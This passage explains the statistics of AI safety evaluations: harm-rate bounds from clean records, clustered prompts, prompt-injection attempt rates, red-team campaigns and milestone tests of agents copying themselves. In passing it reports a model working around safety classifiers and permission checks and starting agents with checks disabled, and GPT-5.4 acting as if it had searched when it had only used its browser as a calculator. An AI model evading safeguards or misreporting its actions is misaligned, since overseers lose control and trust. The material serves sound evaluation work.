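| The odds have fallen to a hundredth | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

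If a model gives no harmful replies on AdvBench, Kaur recommends also reporting the 95% upper limit on its harm rate, which is one in 174.

### Related prompts and repeated answers

Test authors often write many prompts from one template or reword the same request, and such prompts provide less information than unrelated ones, as in the earlier example of 100 scenarios in 30 wordings each. For groups of g related prompts, survey statisticians estimate the effective sample size as

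n_eff = n/[1 + (g − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. It is 0 if the results are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of ten with ρ = 0.1, they would estimate the failure rate about as precisely as 274 independent prompts. In groups of 25, they would be equivalent to about 153.

The formula describes how clustering affects the variance of an average, and Kaur warns that it is only approximate for a clean record. A beta-binomial model, which gives each group its own harm rate, is more reliable. Suppose the average harm rate is 1% and there are 52 groups of ten prompts with ρ = 0.1. The chance of a clean record is 2.6% under the beta-binomial model, and would be 0.5% if all prompts were independent. Putting the effective sample size into the formula for independent prompts gives 6.4%, which overstates the effect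 of clustering in this case.

Kaur illustrates the problem with Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2. Anthropic reported that the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal on 4 of 328 prompts. Treating each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the failure rate. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, and didn't report how many of those were harmful.

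Users receive individual responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment. If one harmful response was enough for Anthropic to count a prompt, between 4 and 20 of the 1,640 responses were harmful, a rate of 0.24% to 1.2%. According to the card, one of the four prompts disrupted the model in about half of its sampled responses, which shows that responses to the same prompt are not independent.

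Sampling only one response per prompt can miss rare failures. Larsen found that for Llama 3.1 8B, one response matched the majority label of 20 responses on 92.5% of prompts, and three responses raised the agreement to 95%. But the majority label is the wrong measure for rare failures, because a prompt that draws harmful instructions in 2 of 20 responses is still labeled "refusal".

### What developers and researchers report

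Kaur proposes that every report of a clean record state the exact numbers of trials and failures, what counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt and the correlation between related prompts. It should also give an upper limit on the harm rate and say which claim the result supports. Developers already have most of these figures or can calculate them from their own data.

In a preliminary review of nine developer documents from 2023 to May 2025, Kaur found only one result with an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None of the documents described how the trials depended on one another.

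According to VentureBeat, Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports prompt injection results by number of attempts. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The attack failed in all 200 attempts in one coding environment. If those attempts were independent, the 95% upper limit on its success rate would be 1.5%.

Without safeguards, the attack on a system that operated a graphical interface succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts. With safeguards, it succeeded 57.1% of the time within 200 attempts. If every attempt without safeguards had an independent 17.8% chance of success, 200 attempts would almost certainly include a success. The actual figure was 78.6% because repeated attacks work much less often in some cases than in others, so the 200-attempt rate can't be extrapolated from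 the single-attempt rate.

The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, or started other agents with permission checks disabled. It puts these at fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions but doesn't give the number of completions monitored, which makes the figure harder to interpret. In ten million completions, a rate just below 0.01% would mean almost a thousand cases.

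Two academic papers from 2026 report their results more fully. *ShallowDefend*, on defending models over several turns of conversation, gives a 95% interval for every safety rate and the number of test dialogues in each of its five safety suites, which ranges from 500 to 1,400. Its interval for the average across suites allows for related test cases. *BioDisclose*, a biomedical safety test, states that its intervals reflect variation across its core scenarios, but not across repeated responses or all possible misuse requests.

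### Benchmark prompts and real conversations

Even a very large test can put a limit on the harm rate only for inputs like its own. Kaur compared prompts from the benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a dataset of conversations with chat models. On a measure based on words and word pairs, the average similarity was 0.18 among benchmark prompts and 0.057 between benchmark prompts and user queries. On a neural measure of similarity in meaning, the averages were 0.19 and 0.055.

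Some of this gap is expected, because the benchmark prompts are all harmful requests, while user queries cover many subjects and may differ from each other as much as they differ from the benchmark prompts. Kaur also describes the two benchmarks as covering a narrow, partly redundant region, but on the distance measures in the same analysis, the benchmarks are about as far from each other as from the user queries.

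The comparison covers only ordinary use. An adversarial benchmark is meant to resemble attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare it with. Average similarity can't replace the density ratio bound W, because it doesn't measure how much more common the prompts that cause failures are in deployment than in the benchmark.

Developers can avoid much of this problem by testing on their own users' conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, June 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes the last reply and everything after it, and has the new model reply instead. Another model then scores the new replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, OpenAI scores real traffic the same way and compares the rates.

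Data on GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 show how little a curated test can reveal about rates in deployment. OpenAI has a test made up of real prompts that previously led models to misbehave. In the extremism category, all four models gave unsafe replies 0.0% of the time on this test, but their production rates were 0.1, 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 per 100,000 replies, respectively. For non-violent wrongdoing, the share of unsafe replies on the test fell from 7.7% for GPT-5.2 to 0.0% for GPT-5.4, while the production rate fell only from 13.2 to 11.4 per 100,000.

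The simulation did better at predicting large changes between models. It got the direction right in 12 of the 13 cases where a rate of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, while the curated test got 7 right. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the predicted rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5.

Some errors were much larger. GPT-5.4 sometimes used its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the production rate was 35.2. Across all 20 categories, the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no more accurate overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for GPT-5.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, not to changes in what users asked.

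The same graders scored the simulated and the real replies, so a good forecast doesn't prove that the graders were right.

Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% of each group of conventional tests.

After releasing GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 production conversations for new kinds of misaligned behaviour and found none. They calculate that the search could rule out only rates of about 0.0029% or more. At that threshold, a behaviour would occur 20 times on average in a sample of this size. Their limit is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give, because they assume that the search reliably finds a behaviour only if it occurs at least ten times, and because they allow for up to ten new kinds of behaviour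 at once.

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. For rarer and more serious failures, it still relies on red-teaming and other targeted tests. The sample also excluded business and API traffic, conversations with file attachments, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, so it could not include triggers found only in those groups.

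OpenAI acknowledges that outside evaluators generally can't get users' private conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the simulation with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. Estimates this accurate are still useful for common misbehaviour, but a public collection can't contain a trigger that first appears in a new product.

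### Red-team campaigns

Kaur extends the likelihood ratio to testers who choose their queries. Let q₁ be the probability that a red-team campaign produces a harmful reply from an unsafe model, and q₀ the same probability for an acceptably safe one. If n independent campaigns all fail to produce one, the likelihood ratio is

Λ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]^n

With q₁ = 0.9 and q₀ = 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine. A fixed test comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05% would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if q₀ were 0.85, one failed campaign would cut the odds by only a third, and five failed campaigns would provide less evidence than one with q₀ = 0.1. If q₀ were also 0.9, a failed campaign would provide no evidence. A campaign with a high attack success rate is therefore informative only if it succeeds much less often against safe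 models.

In this calculation one campaign is one trial, even if it includes a hundred queries, because each query depends on the answers to the earlier ones. A second trial requires another team to start from the beginning without knowing what the first team found. Kaur expects that counting each query as a trial is the most likely way for evaluators to overstate their evidence.

Testers can estimate q₁ by running the campaign on a model known to be unsafe, although Kaur notes that almost no laboratory reports the result. A precise estimate also takes many campaigns. If nine out of ten succeed, the 95% interval for q₁ is about 55% to 99.7%. With q₀ = 0.1, a failed campaign against the new model could then cut the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of only two or by more than 300. Estimating q₀ is harder, because testers need a model they already know is acceptably safe.

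The known unsafe model also has to fail in the same way as the model under test. A team may break an openly harmful model nine times out of ten and still have almost no chance of guessing a secret passphrase. Several campaigns can all fail for this same reason. Suppose every campaign breaks the same 90% of unsafe models and never breaks the other 10%. Each campaign then has q₁ = 0.9, but an unsafe model survives five campaigns with probability 0.1, not 0.1⁵. With q₀ = 0.1 and independent results for safe models, five failed campaigns cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of about six, while the formula gives a factor of 59,049.

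### Tasks with several steps

Some evaluations test whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with many steps, such as setting up a copy of itself on another computer. Agents rarely complete the whole task, so testers divide it into milestones and start the agent several times from a prepared state before each one. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates what a record of no successes in such a test implies about repeated attempts in deployment.

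Phuong and colleagues (2024) tested Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra on a task with four milestones, and both models failed all ten runs at every milestone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this result to ask how many attempts an agent could make in deployment before its probability of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. An attempt is one try at one milestone.

If the probabilities of passing the four milestones are p₁ to p₄, the chance of 40 failures is

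[(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)]^10

The tester rules out every combination of the four pass probabilities that gives less than a 2.5% chance of seeing no passes in the 40 tests. Among the remaining combinations, the product of the four probabilities is largest when each is 1 − 0.025^(1/40), or about 8.8%. The probability of passing all four in a row is therefore at most 0.088⁴, or about one in 16,600.

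How much this limits the risk over many attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails:

- **A failure sends the agent back to the start.** It can finish only with four successes in a row. In B attempts such a run can end at B − 3 different points, so the probability of completion is at most (B − 3) × 0.088⁴. This stays below 1% for up to 169 attempts, and a computer-assisted calculation raises the number to 185.
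- **The agent keeps every milestone it has passed.** It needs only four successes in total, in any of its B attempts. With an 8.8% chance each time, the probability of completion is 0.8% after 10 attempts and 1.2% after 11, so the record supports only 10.

The more attempts there are, the more the number of tests needed depends on whether failures erase progress. To keep the risk of completing a four-milestone task below 0.01% over a million attempts, a tester needs about 1,200 clean runs if failures erase all progress and about 16 million if they erase none.

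Splitting the task into milestones lets a tester set the limit of one in 16,600 with 40 short runs instead of about 61,000 failed runs of the whole task. This assumes that the agent's chance of passing each milestone in deployment is no higher than from the prepared state, whatever has happened earlier. The test doesn't check this assumption, and Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite Højmark and colleagues (2024), who report that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks.

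The assumption can be badly wrong if a single hidden factor affects every step. Suppose the agent passes every milestone when it has a certain combination of tools, present in 8.8% of deployments, and passes none otherwise. A fresh attempt at any one milestone then succeeds 8.8% of the time, which is compatible with the clean record if the tester draws a new combination for each run. But the agent also has an 8.8% chance of completing the task in four attempts, nearly nine times the permitted risk, whether or not failures erase its progress.
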